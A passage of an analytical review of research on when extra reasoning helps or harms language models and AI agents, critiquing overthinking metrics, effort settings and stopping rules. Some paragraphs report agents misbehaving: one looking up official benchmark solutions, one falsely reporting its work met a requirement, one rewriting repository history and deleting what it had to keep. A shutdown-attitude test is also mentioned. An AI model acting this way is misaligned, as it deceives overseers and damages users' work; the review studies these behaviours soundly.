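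Longer reasoning can also change answers that are neither right nor wrong. In a test of attitudes to being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the answer that accepted it 60% of the time with no reasoning and 47% with the most reasoning. It often added that it couldn't tell whether its preference to continue was real or simulated. o3's rate rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. Most of the 14 other safety tests showed weak trends or none.

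### Stopping with the benefit of hindsight

Some traces reach the correct answer and then end on a wrong one, which is called harmful overthinking. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon et al., 2026) measured how often this happens by cutting each trace at every line break and adding a sentence announcing that the model had suddenly found the answer, which made the model give one. It then calculated the score each model would have had if it had stopped at its first correct answer. The table gives the results for two text-only models on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a 2025 mathematics contest (AIME).

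| Model and test | No written reasoning | Full trace | Stopping at the first correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3, AIME | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| InternS1, AIME | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

Caldarella and colleagues also found gains on all six sets of questions about images. They give the improvement as up to 21% in the abstract, though some of their detailed results are larger. They infer that models are limited by their inability to stop reasoning at the right time, as well as by their ability to reason.

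However, stopping in hindsight can't lower a score, because it counts a question as solved if the model was right at any point, including the end. The gain equals the rate of harmful overthinking, since both count the questions on which the model was right at some point but wrong at the end. For Qwen3 on the science questions, both are 22.1%. The two figures are therefore a single finding, and it would be positive for almost any model whose answers sometimes change.

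Suppose a model has an independent 30% chance of being right at each of ten checkpoints. Thinking longer neither helps nor hurts, because its accuracy is the same at the last checkpoint as at the first. The chance that it is wrong at all ten is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%, so it would score 97% if it stopped at its first correct answer. Yet 67% of its traces would count as harmful overthinking because they reach a correct answer but end on a wrong one.

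The measure can show a lot of harm even when thinking helps. In the second row below, the model's chance of being right rises by five percentage points at each checkpoint, and in the third row, the model never changes its answer.

| Model | Right at first checkpoint | Right at last checkpoint | Right in hindsight | "Harmful overthinking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses afresh each time | 30% | 30% | 97% | 67% |
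| Guesses afresh but improves | 10% | 55% | 98% | 43% |
| Keeps its first answer | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0% |

The figures in the last column depend mainly on how often the answer changes, and they grow with the number of checkpoints. When a model makes several separate attempts at a question, researchers often report how often at least one is right. They don't treat the difference between that figure and the score of a single attempt as evidence that the later attempts did harm.

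Real models don't guess afresh at every line, so the example exaggerates the problem. Caldarella and colleagues offer evidence that their results are not just chance. They found harmful overthinking in 24% of free-form questions, where the model has to produce its own answer, but only 11% of multiple-choice questions. If the model were guessing blindly, one would expect a higher rate on multiple-choice questions, because it would hit the right answer more often with only a few options.

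This is a good argument against blind guessing, but it doesn't rule out a model that wavers between two plausible answers, which can happen just as easily on a free-form question. Free-form questions may also be harder, which would raise the highest possible rate of harmful overthinking. A model that ends up right on 83% of a test can't show more than 17% harmful overthinking, however unstable its reasoning is. Longer traces would also widen the difference by providing more checkpoints.

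The researchers also repeated part of the study with different random seeds and found that the same questions tended to need short or long traces before the first correct answer. But the guessing model would show the same pattern if some questions were easier for it than others. It would usually reach the right answer sooner on a question where it had an 80% chance of guessing right than on one where it had a 10% chance.

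They used another language model to classify the errors in 4,842 traces that had gone from right to wrong. Most were lapses of logic or misreadings of an image, and few were calculation mistakes. In one trace, the model correctly counted six missing bricks, then checked again and answered five. In each of these cases the model ended with a worse answer, as did the exam candidate who crossed out a correct one. But the students who changed their exam answers gained more marks than they lost, and judging the models would likewise require counting the traces that went from wrong to right.

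Other results in the paper suggest that the models gained more than they lost. In the table above, full traces scored 19 to 33 points higher than no written reasoning. Image questions showed smaller gains in nearly every case. Caldarella and colleagues also tried stopping the model once its answer had stayed the same for five steps, a rule that doesn't require knowing the right answer. This cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. If the later reasoning had done more harm than good on average, stopping early should have raised accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that nobody could use hindsight stopping in practice. It shows how much a perfect judge of the model's answers could gain, not how much the extra thinking lost.

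### Steps that a task needs

Some tasks require a long chain of exact steps, and one mistake spoils the result. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied such tasks, including puzzles in which the solver puts a row of items into a given order by swapping neighbours. They defined a puzzle's depth as the fewest swaps that would solve it. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 swaps, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. Across 12 models, accuracy fell to 50% at depths between 19 and 31.

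In slides for the machine-learning conference ICML, Guo and colleagues summarise the work as "Longer reasoning makes exact tasks worse, not better". The fall in accuracy with depth doesn't support this, because a deeper puzzle is a different and harder puzzle. A puzzle that needs 30 swaps can't be solved in 10, so lower accuracy on it doesn't show that stopping earlier would help.

Their model of the errors is still useful. If the chance of a mistake at step *i* is ε<sub>0</sub> + g*i*, then the chance of completing *m* steps without a mistake is at most

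exp(−ε<sub>0</sub>m − g m(m + 1)/2).

For GPT-4o, Guo and colleagues use ε<sub>0</sub> = 0.02 and g = 0.001. The first step then has about a 2% chance of going wrong and the thirtieth about 5%. The formula gives accuracies of 77% for 10 steps, 50% for 22 and 34% for 30, close to the measured ones. They chose ε<sub>0</sub> and g to fit the same data, so the match doesn't independently confirm the formula. If the risk stayed at 2% per step, the model would get all 30 steps right about 55% of the time.

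They suggest that the risk grows because the model's attention spreads over more text. In the models they could inspect, attention did spread out as accuracy fell. But both changed with depth, so the correlation doesn't establish that the spread of attention caused the drop in accuracy.

If every step carries a risk, unnecessary steps could do harm, at least when the answer depends on them. Guo and colleagues tested this in only one condition, where they directly asked the models to reason at greater length about the same puzzles. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from zero, so the test gave no sign of harm.

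Telling a model how many swaps the best solution needed raised its accuracy by 3.6 to 6.9 points. That number is a clue to the solution, so the improvement doesn't show that the models had been thinking too long, though it may mean that some of their normal traces were the wrong length.

Giving the models a program that could search for the solution had a far greater effect. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, accuracy rose from 17–42% to 76–94%. The program uses no facts beyond the puzzle itself, so running it still counts as deliberation in the sense used here. As with Ghosal's separate attempts, the models did better when they did not have to do all the work in one long trace.

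### Assigning the budget at random

Wang proposes an experiment that would measure the effect of extra reasoning more directly. Researchers would run the same model on the same question many times and assign each run a random token budget. When the reasoning ended or the budget ran out, they would ask for a final answer in the same way every time. Because the budgets would be random, the runs with large budgets would not tend to have harder questions or more early mistakes than the rest.

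If accuracy rose with the reasoning budget, the extra reasoning would improve the model's choices on average, even if its failed traces were longer than its successful ones. If accuracy levelled off while the traces kept growing, most of the added text would be wasted. If accuracy fell, the extra reasoning would make the choices worse. To find out whether longer reasoning did more harm than good overall, the researchers would also have to weigh the change in accuracy against the added tokens and delay.

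The reasoning budget should be an upper limit, not a required length. A limit removes reasoning the model would otherwise have done, so it tests whether the model thinks too long without one. Ghosal's method adds reasoning the model would not otherwise have done, so it tests a different question. Some researchers have already cut reasoning traces at preset points chosen without using the right answer, which comes close to Wang's design.

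Detecting a small effect takes many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 78%, researchers would need about 6,500 runs at each reasoning budget, or somewhat fewer if they used the same questions at both budgets. With a contest of only 30 problems, they would need around 200 attempts at each problem for every budget.

Researchers would also have to report results by question, because average accuracy can rise even when longer reasoning makes some answers worse. Suppose longer reasoning lowers a model's accuracy on easy questions from 95% to 90% and raises it on hard ones from 40% to 50%. If half the questions are easy, overall accuracy rises from 67.5% to 70%, and it might seem that the model should reason longer on every question. But if it did so only on the hard ones, its overall accuracy would be 72.5%.

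## Whether more thinking helps AI agents that must act

An AI agent here means a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. A model answering a mathematics question has everything it needs in the question, but an agent can also learn from the results of its actions. It might open a file, change a line of code, run a test and read the error message before it thinks again. Thinking longer can therefore also hurt an agent because it may be working out something it could have checked in a moment, and because its surroundings may change while it thinks.

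Suppose the delivery robot can look at the bridge before it chooses a route, but looking reduces its payoff by 0.5. Knowing for certain whether the bridge is open raises its expected payoff from 5 to 7, so looking first gives it a net 6.5. Running its computation once gave it a net 5.4, so the robot should look. Once it has looked, the value of computation is negative because there is nothing left to find out.

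Now suppose the robot has seen that the bridge is open, but an open bridge has a 5% chance of closing permanently each minute. After 14 minutes, the chance that it is still open is about 49%, so Route B is worth less than 5 and the robot should take A or look again.

Checking the result of each step also lets an agent correct a mistake before relying on it, which stops errors from building up as they do in a long forecast. But the agent's record of the task keeps growing, and models tend to make more mistakes when they read their own earlier ones.

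Experiments on agents are hard to interpret. When a user raises an agent's effort setting, the agent usually reasons more at each step, but it may also take more steps and so gather more observations. A change in its score therefore doesn't prove that the extra deliberation helped or hurt.

### Planning instead of looking

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, made the first large study of overthinking in agents. They collected 4,018 records (3,908 according to their results section) of 19 models trying to fix reported faults in real software. They define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning when the agent should have sought feedback from its surroundings, so a long reasoning trace isn't overthinking in itself.

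They found three patterns. Some agents kept elaborating their plans and carried out little of them. Some gave up, or declared the task finished, because of a result they had only imagined. Others responded to an error by issuing several actions at once, each dependent on the one before, without waiting to see whether any had worked. Only the first pattern is paralysis. In the other two, the agent stops or acts too soon, without observing enough.

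Another language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, read each record and scored it from 0 to 10 for overthinking, without knowing whether the agent had fixed the fault. Four experts scored 20 of the records, and their scores agreed closely with the model's. Each extra point on the scale was associated with a drop in the share of faults fixed of about 8 percentage points for reasoning models and about 16 for other models.

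This is a correlation across models, and smaller models, which tended to have higher overthinking scores, are also worse at programming, which could explain the link. OpenAI's o1, at low effort, fixed 21.0% of the faults in a single attempt. When Cuadron and colleagues ran it twice on each fault and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, it fixed 27.3%. This partly answers the objection, because the score was related to success even when the model and the fault were the same. But a high score may still be a result of failure, since an agent that is stuck has more reason to plan or give up.

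At high effort, o1 had a slightly lower overthinking score than at low effort (2.4 against 2.8) and fixed more faults (29.1% against 21.0%), which is not what the paper's title suggests, though the cost rose from $400 to $1,400. Letting o1 call its tools through a built-in interface made a bigger difference, raising its success rate from 29.1% to 47.7% and lowering its overthinking score to 1.05. Some of the apparent overthinking may therefore have come from how the researchers connected the model to its tools. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

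### Thought that changes nothing

Much of what newer agents write seems to make no difference to what they do. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to mark the unnecessary parts of agents' records. It marked about 18% of the output tokens. Most of the marked text came from detours, such as approaches that led nowhere, though many of these were reasonable at the time. The rest was repetition, filler and requests for information the agent already had.

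To test these judgements, the researchers deleted the repetition and filler from Kimi K3's reasoning at each turn, then had the model choose its action using only what was left.

| Reasoning deleted | Software faults fixed | Tool-use tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Repetition and filler (41% and 46% of the reasoning) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All | 73.0% | 56.0% |

Over two-fifths of the reasoning could be deleted with little effect, but the reasoning as a whole raised success on the software tasks by 16 percentage points. The experiment doesn't quite show that Kimi K3 could have skipped the deleted sentences, because it had already written them and later sentences may have depended on them. The marking was also fallible. In a related test, deleting the marked text from the first turn of the tool-use tasks lowered success from 75.3% to 65.6%.

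Raising Kimi K3's effort setting from low to high increased its success rate across the benchmarks from 69.7% to 78.4%. Going from high to the maximum used another 0.8 million tokens and brought no measurable improvement. Of those extra tokens, 81% went to tasks that Kimi K3 either solved at both settings or failed at both. On the tasks it solved at both, the maximum setting cost 1.62 times as much as the high setting.

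Zeng and colleagues' judge still rated about two-thirds of the reasoning at the maximum setting as useful. This is possible because the judge rated whether each passage contributed anything to its own run, and a passage can contribute even if a shorter run would have ended the same way.

### Thinking the same thing again

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an agent that wasted thought because it couldn't keep its conclusions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, scored on how efficiently the agent plays compared with people.

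The benchmark's standard software discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the text passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol's input included its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each action.

OpenAI then ran the games with software that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as many tokens and spent less time thinking before each action.

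Working out the rules of a game is useful the first time, and the new software let GPT-5.6 Sol reuse the result, so its improvement shouldn't be attributed to thinking less. Lowering the effort setting might also have shortened the reasoning, but it would not have restored the model's earlier conclusions. You can't tell from a token count whether an agent is analysing a hard position or rediscovering what it knew a minute ago.

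OpenAI's headline figures combine the two changes. The summaries also preserved earlier observations, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from retained reasoning. OpenAI was testing its own model and recommending its own product, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

### Gains that may not repay their cost

FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research agents, tested leading models on more than 150 web research tasks. *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* (Mühlbacher, 2026) gives these results for low and high effort.

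| Model | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 53.1% → 55.0% | $0.24 → $0.55 | 159 → 461 seconds |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 54.9% → 54.8% | $0.31 → $0.46 | 413 → 375 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% → 47.9% | $0.05 → $0.14 | 390 → 631 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% → 48.1% | $0.25 → $0.39 | 526 → 582 seconds |

Mühlbacher says GPT-5 lost three points, but his table shows a loss of 1.5. He reports no margins of error, and with about 150 tasks, a change of one or two points in either direction could easily be due to chance. The results are better evidence that high effort raised costs than that it made the answers worse. He suggests that the models used the extra effort to second-guess good findings and chase marginal sources, but he reports no measurements of this.

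The gain for Claude 4.6 Opus may be real. If each point of score represents one task in a hundred, every additional success cost about $16 and took more than four hours of running time. That would not be worthwhile for someone checking an opening time, but it might be well worth it for someone investigating a company before buying it.

In trading, both the gains and the costs are sums of money. Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, had three models rank the same 100 American stocks on each of 241 days in 2024. A fixed rule then bought the ten highest-ranked stocks and bet against the ten lowest. The models therefore did not choose their own actions, but the design isolates deliberation well because each model received the same information whether or not it reasoned.

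Chen and Wang compared low reasoning effort with the least reasoning each model allowed nine times. None of the comparisons established a worthwhile gain after trading costs, although the margins of error were generally too wide to rule one out. They then repeated part of the experiment several times on 48 of the dates. With company names removed from the news, DeepSeek's model earned 0.09 percentage points a day less at low effort than with no reasoning (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.16). If this difference is real, reasoning worsened the model's choices. But it is one of several comparisons, so it needs repeating on another year's data.

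In *Quant-Arena*, Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a task closer to a professional trader's. Each model wrote a program for picking Chinese stocks, tested up to five versions on 2022 and 2023 data, and submitted one, which the researchers ran on 2024 data. Six of the nine models scored best at a thinking setting below the highest.

The highest effort setting scored best for only three of the nine models, but most models had several settings, so luck alone would put the highest first for about 2.4 of the nine if effort made no difference. Seven of the nine scored higher at their highest setting than at their lowest, which suggests that more effort helps. Qian and colleagues ran each model only once at each setting, so neither comparison is strong evidence.

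### Tasks solved at low effort and failed at high effort

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models across their effort settings. One test was Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Every model failed some tasks at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from "high" to "xhigh", the top setting tested, it failed eight tasks it had previously solved and solved five it had previously failed, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

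Some of the lost tasks may be worsened choices, but Sun and colleagues warn that ordinary variation between runs can produce the same pattern. They ran each of these tasks only once per setting. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% chance of solving each of 26 of the tasks, whatever its effort. On average, it would solve 6.5 of them at only the first setting and another 6.5 at only the second, for a total of 13 changes, the number observed. Chance would split 13 changes at least as unevenly as eight to five more than half the time.

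To check, Sun and colleagues analysed published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks with four runs at each setting. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Claude Sonnet 5 still lost 12 tasks and gained 7 when it went from high to xhigh. Luck can produce losses even under this strict rule. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task on each run at either setting, the task will count as lost 18% of the time. They conclude that the reversals occurred at rates comparable to chance.

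Individual runs show how extra work can spoil a result. GLM-5.2 passed a code repository cleanup task at a lower effort setting. At maximum effort, it did more checking but also rewrote the repository's history and removed something it had to keep. An agent's own checks also help only if they test the right thing. In another task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting reported that its work met a numerical requirement, but the official test showed that it did not.

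Gains at higher effort can be misleading too. On 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which asks agents to fix or extend real software, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 61.4% at low effort to 77.3% at xhigh. But the files included a history of later changes, where an agent could find the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read that solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, it solved 59.1% of tasks at both settings. The extra effort led it to look up more answers, with no sign that it reasoned better.

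Turning reasoning on can also change more than how much a model thinks. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, solved 28 of the 44 original tasks with reasoning off, 8 at low effort and 29 at maximum effort. The drop to 8 is too large to be luck, but Inkling's training may explain it. The company trained the model with a penalty for each token that depends on the effort setting, so at low effort it may have learned to take fewer actions as well as think less. The result therefore doesn't by itself show that a little thought is worse than none.

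### A game that does not wait

Software usually doesn't change while an agent thinks, but *LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tested agents in *League of Legends*, a battle game that kept running while they reasoned. The agents saw screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard. Each of the 36 tasks set a goal, such as buying an item or destroying a tower, with a time limit of 5 to 20 minutes. Two experienced players showed that all 36 were possible. The table shows how many tasks each model completed.

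| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra took an average of 7.5 seconds to respond at low effort and 16.7 seconds at high effort, so its average number of responses per task fell from 44 to 27. In one run at medium effort, it received a screenshot of its character fighting monsters and took 145 seconds to reply. By then the character had killed one monster and died, so the reply, a click on a spot in the fight, came too late to be useful. The next screenshot showed a warning about inactivity.

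Yu doesn't claim to have shown that delay caused the lower scores. GPT-6.1 Sol's response time rose and then fell as its effort increased. Each model attempted each task only once per setting, so the difference between nine successes and six could easily be luck. The results don't suggest that high effort helped, but there are too few of them to show that it hurt.

Responding quickly was not enough to play well either. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took less than three seconds per response at low effort, but in one recorded run it kept clicking in the wrong places and spent many of its turns stuck in the game's shop.

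A better test would pause the game while the agent thinks. If GPT-6 Astra then did better at high effort than at low, its reasoning would be useful, and the delay would explain why high effort did worse when the game kept running. If high effort still did worse, the reasoning itself would be worsening its choices.

### Where higher effort helps

More thinking helps most clearly on long programming tasks, where the files don't change while the agent thinks and it can test its work. Sun and colleagues used the repeated DeepSWE runs to estimate how often at least one of two attempts would succeed. The costs below are averages per task and include a second attempt only when the first failed.

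| Model | Two attempts at low effort | Two attempts at xhigh effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% ($0.03) | 70.6% ($0.43) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% ($0.61) | 72.0% ($2.38) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 79.9% ($6.04) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% ($3.81) | 64.2% ($17.61) |

These gains are much too large and consistent to be luck. For GPT-5.6 Sol, each additional success cost about $21, which is less than 20 minutes' pay for an average American software developer. The gains could still not be worth it if someone had to wait for the result. Sun and colleagues estimate that the user's waiting time is often worth more than the computing costs.

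Deliberation can't explain all of the improvement at higher effort, because effort also changes how much an agent does. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the agent averaged 14.7 model calls at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh. In the DeepSWE runs, reasoning made up at most 15% of the cost. Zeng and colleagues' deletion experiment is better evidence that the thinking itself matters, because Kimi K3's success rate on software faults fell from 89% to 73% when it had to act without its reasoning.

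However, Sun and colleagues cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large comparison of agents by Sayash Kapoor and others, which found that higher effort reduced accuracy in most of its runs. So the benefit on DeepSWE may not extend to other kinds of task or to agents that use different software.

A little reasoning can greatly reduce how much an agent has to do. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna could solve at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. Turning reasoning off made these tasks 4.6 times as expensive. On two sets of tasks, Kimi K3 likewise wrote about 12 times as much in its replies and tool requests with no reasoning as it did at low effort.

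*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports 720 supply-chain negotiations by GPT-5.2. All of them ended in a deal, but the average number of rounds fell from 2.95 at low effort to 2.53 at high effort. Higher effort didn't significantly increase the value of the deals or change how the two sides divided it. The extra reasoning is therefore worthwhile only if finishing sooner saves the negotiators more than the reasoning costs.

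## Whether an agent can learn when to stop

More reasoning helped agents on some tasks and changed nothing on others, so an agent would do best if it could tell which kind of task it had. Whether overthinking is a lasting limit or a flaw of current training depends on whether developers can train models to do this. So far, training has removed a good deal of wasted thought, but there is much less evidence that models can recognise when further thought would make an answer worse.

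### How much a perfect judge could gain

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much six openly available models could gain by stopping at the best moment. They gave each model 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming, and recorded 16 reasoning traces for each question. They then cut every trace at intervals of about 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. They used the share of right answers as the model's accuracy at that point.

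On average, 64.3% of the tokens came after accuracy first reached its highest measured value, and accuracy at the end of the trace was 9.03 percentage points below that peak. The table gives averages for the six models.

| Test | Right with no reasoning | Right with the full trace | Tokens after the peak | Fall from the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (AIME) | 13.1% | 67.2% | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
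| Easier mathematics (MATH-500) | 69.1% | 94.6% | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| Science (GPQA) | 37.0% | 63.2% | 61.4% | 17.0 points |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 25.8% | 62.1% | 59.9% | 12.4 points |

The models wrote the largest share of unnecessary tokens on the easier mathematics problems, where they lost the least accuracy.

The measured peak is too high because it is the highest of several noisy scores. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right at each of ten cuts, the last being the end of the trace, so further reasoning makes no difference. If it is scored on sixteen answers at each cut, the scores will vary by chance, and the highest will average about 87%. The model will then seem to lose 17 points by the end, and on average more than half of the trace will come after the false peak. With only four answers at each cut, the apparent loss would be 28 points.

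Guan and colleagues checked for this error by recalculating the average fall with fewer answers per cut. It was 11.07 points with 4 answers, 9.87 with 8, 9.34 with 12 and 9.03 with all 16. The fall was still shrinking at 16, and they don't claim that 16 answers are enough to find the true peak. The figures closely fit a pattern in which the excess is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers. If that pattern continued, the fall would level off at about 7 points. The paper's 95% confidence interval, 8.36 to 9.72, accounts only for the choice of questions and traces, not for this error.

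Even an exact measurement of the peak wouldn't show that later reasoning did harm on average. Suppose that halfway through every trace a model has an even chance of being right, and that by the end it has settled on the right answer in half of its traces and a wrong one in the rest. The peak is 100% in the traces that end with the right answer and 50% in the others, which averages 75%. The average fall from the peak is then 25 points, even though accuracy is 50% both halfway through and at the end. Like Caldarella's hindsight scores, the fall from the peak measures what a perfect judge could gain.

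Lucky guesses may explain part of the large fall on the science questions, which are multiple-choice. Contest answers are hard to guess because they are whole numbers up to 999, and the fall on those questions was much smaller, although the models' final accuracy was similar. Guessing is less likely to explain the fall on the programming questions.

### Three kinds of stopping rule

A stopping rule can determine whether an agent reasons at all, set a token budget for each question, or end the reasoning when some sign appears in the trace. The delivery robot can benefit from the third kind of rule. If each run of its computation reduces its payoff by 0.1, making three runs and following the majority gives a net payoff of 6.18. Stopping as soon as two results agree leads to the same choices with an average of 2.32 runs, which raises the net payoff to 6.25.

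Guan and colleagues calculated the highest score each kind of stopping rule could achieve on their recorded traces, given the accuracy at every cut. Full traces scored 72.3%.

| Stopping rule | Highest possible accuracy | Token budget needed to match full traces |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before starting | about 73% | 71.4% of the full amount |
| Fix a budget for each question | about 76% | 35.0% |
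| Stop during each trace | about 81% | 14.2% |

The order in the table follows from what each rule can do, and only the sizes of the gaps depend on the data. A rule that sets budgets can reproduce any decision made before starting, because a budget can be zero or unlimited. A rule that stops each trace separately can reproduce any budget.

The 81% and the 9-point fall are the same result, since both come from stopping every trace at its own measured peak. The 76% is a better measure of harm because all 16 traces for a question share one budget, so a single trace that reaches the right answer early and then abandons it has little effect. Even with budgets chosen in hindsight, the models gained less than 4 points over full traces. Reasoning had raised their accuracy from 36% to 72%, so on average these models gained far more accuracy by thinking than they lost by thinking too long.

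The possible token savings are larger, but they also depend partly on hindsight. A judge who knows that the model will fail a question can stop it immediately, saving thousands of tokens without lowering its score.

Guan and colleagues then tested one published method of each kind. ThinkSwitcher predicts from the question how accurate the model will be with and without reasoning, and turns reasoning on if the predicted gain is large enough. Predictive Scheduling predicts how many tokens the question needs. ThinkBrake works during the trace, stopping it at the end of a step if the probability that the model will end its reasoning there is close enough to the probability of the most likely other token.

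All three methods did worse than the best possible rule of their kind. Guan and colleagues plot the gaps but don't state their size. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because no real method knows which answers are right. Guan and colleagues also had to adapt the methods to their data, which may have made the methods perform worse. But they counted only the tokens in the traces and left out the work of deciding when to stop, which makes the methods look better than they are.

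Traces also vary too much for a stopping rule based only on the question to work well. Two traces by the same model on the same question differed by an average of 20 percentage points in the share of tokens that came after the peak. Rules based on the trace itself can account for this variation, but they need a reliable sign of when to stop. Caldarella's team stopped a model once its answer had settled, which saved tokens but did not reduce harmful overthinking.

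### Training with a price on computation

Developers can also train the model itself to reason only when it is worthwhile. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based their training on the value of computation. For a question *x* with the right answer *y*, the reward for a reasoning trace *z* is

log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − γ × (number of tokens in z).

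The first two terms measure how much the trace raises the model's probability of giving the right answer, and γ is the penalty per token. Suppose the penalty for 100 tokens is 0.5. A 100-token trace that raises the probability from 25% to 75% gains 1.1, which is more than the penalty. One that raises it from 90% to 99% gains only 0.1, so the model would do better to answer immediately.

The researchers started with two Llama models, of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote four traces for every training question. They kept the traces whose reward was above the average for that question, trained the model on them, and repeated the process for five rounds. Since each trace is compared only with others for the same question, the second term is equal for all of them and doesn't affect which ones are kept. The method therefore favours traces that make the right answer likely in few tokens.

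The model avoids the regress of deciding how long to decide because its designers set the penalty for longer reasoning and it learns when to stop in advance, during training. The training also uses known correct answers rather than the model's own estimate of how useful its reasoning was.

De Sabbata and colleagues compared their method with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on whichever of its own reasoning traces end in the right answer, regardless of their length. Averaged over four sets of questions, their method used 23% fewer tokens than STaR with the smaller model and 32% fewer with the larger. It was also slightly more accurate with both models.

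A model could achieve this by writing less on every question, without learning when reasoning helps. To check, the researchers compared questions the model could answer without reasoning with questions it could not. The smaller model's traces were 50% shorter on the easy questions than on the hard ones, compared with 34% under STaR. For the larger model, the figures were 36.0% and 35.9%, so it had learned to be brief but had become no better at adjusting to difficulty.

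On a broad test that was not part of the training, the larger model also did worse than its STaR version, scoring 36.4 against 40.2 on a rescaled measure of accuracy. De Sabbata and colleagues call the two methods' performance similar, but judging by their margins of error, chance would seldom produce a gap this large. The smaller model scored a little higher than its STaR version. A model that learns to stop on familiar questions may therefore stop too early on others, though the evidence is weak because only one of the two models did worse. The researchers did not test agents, for which the reward would also have to include a penalty for using tools.

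### Whether models already signal that they are done

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), from Beihang University and ByteDance, make a stronger claim in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* They argue that reasoning models can already identify when to stop, and that the usual way of generating text hides this ability.

A language model normally draws each token at random according to its probabilities, and the trace ends when it draws the end-of-reasoning marker. Huang and colleagues instead extended several traces in parallel and, at each step, kept those with the highest average log-probability per token so far. When the end marker became a likely next token in one of these traces, the marker consistently ranked first.

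On 100 mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 92% right with this search, using an average of 2,609 tokens per answer. With ordinary generation, it got 84% right and averaged 3,419 tokens. When the researchers ranked traces only by the probability of their latest token, the answers were shorter still, but only 79% were right. Ending early was therefore not enough to improve accuracy, and the quality of the whole trace also mattered.

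These results show that a model's probabilities contain information about which traces are good. But the search compares several traces and abandons most of them, so the results don't show that a model in the middle of a single trace can detect that it should stop. The token counts leave out the abandoned traces. The experiment also limited answers to 10,000 tokens, which would penalise a long trace even if its reasoning was sound.

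Other evidence suggests that models contain such information but use it imperfectly. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies in which simple detectors could determine from a model's internal activity whether its answer was correct. Other studies in the survey found that models reason more as problems get harder, but less on the hardest ones, even with plenty of tokens left. Trace length may also reflect how far a problem is from the model's training data rather than how much work the problem requires.

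Huang and colleagues turned their search into a training method. Their program SAGE extends several traces by whole reasoning steps, keeps the most probable, and stops when one of them ends. During training, SAGE produced two of the eight attempts at each question, and the model generated the other six in the ordinary way. The table compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a length penalty designed by Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette, all for the 7-billion-parameter model.

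| Further training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% (3,871 tokens) | 51.9% (11,305 tokens) |
| Length penalty | 89.8% (2,408) | 51.9% (6,667) |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 92.0% (3,219) | 52.5% (8,424) |
| Reinforcement learning with SAGE | 93.0% (2,141) | 55.3% (6,422) |

SAGE shortened the answers by more than 40% on both tests without lowering accuracy. Some of this reduction came from the further training, since ordinary reinforcement learning also shortened answers. The extra accuracy on AIME 2024 is about one problem in 30. Four other published methods for making reasoning more efficient, including the length penalty, lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 1.8 to 4.3 points.

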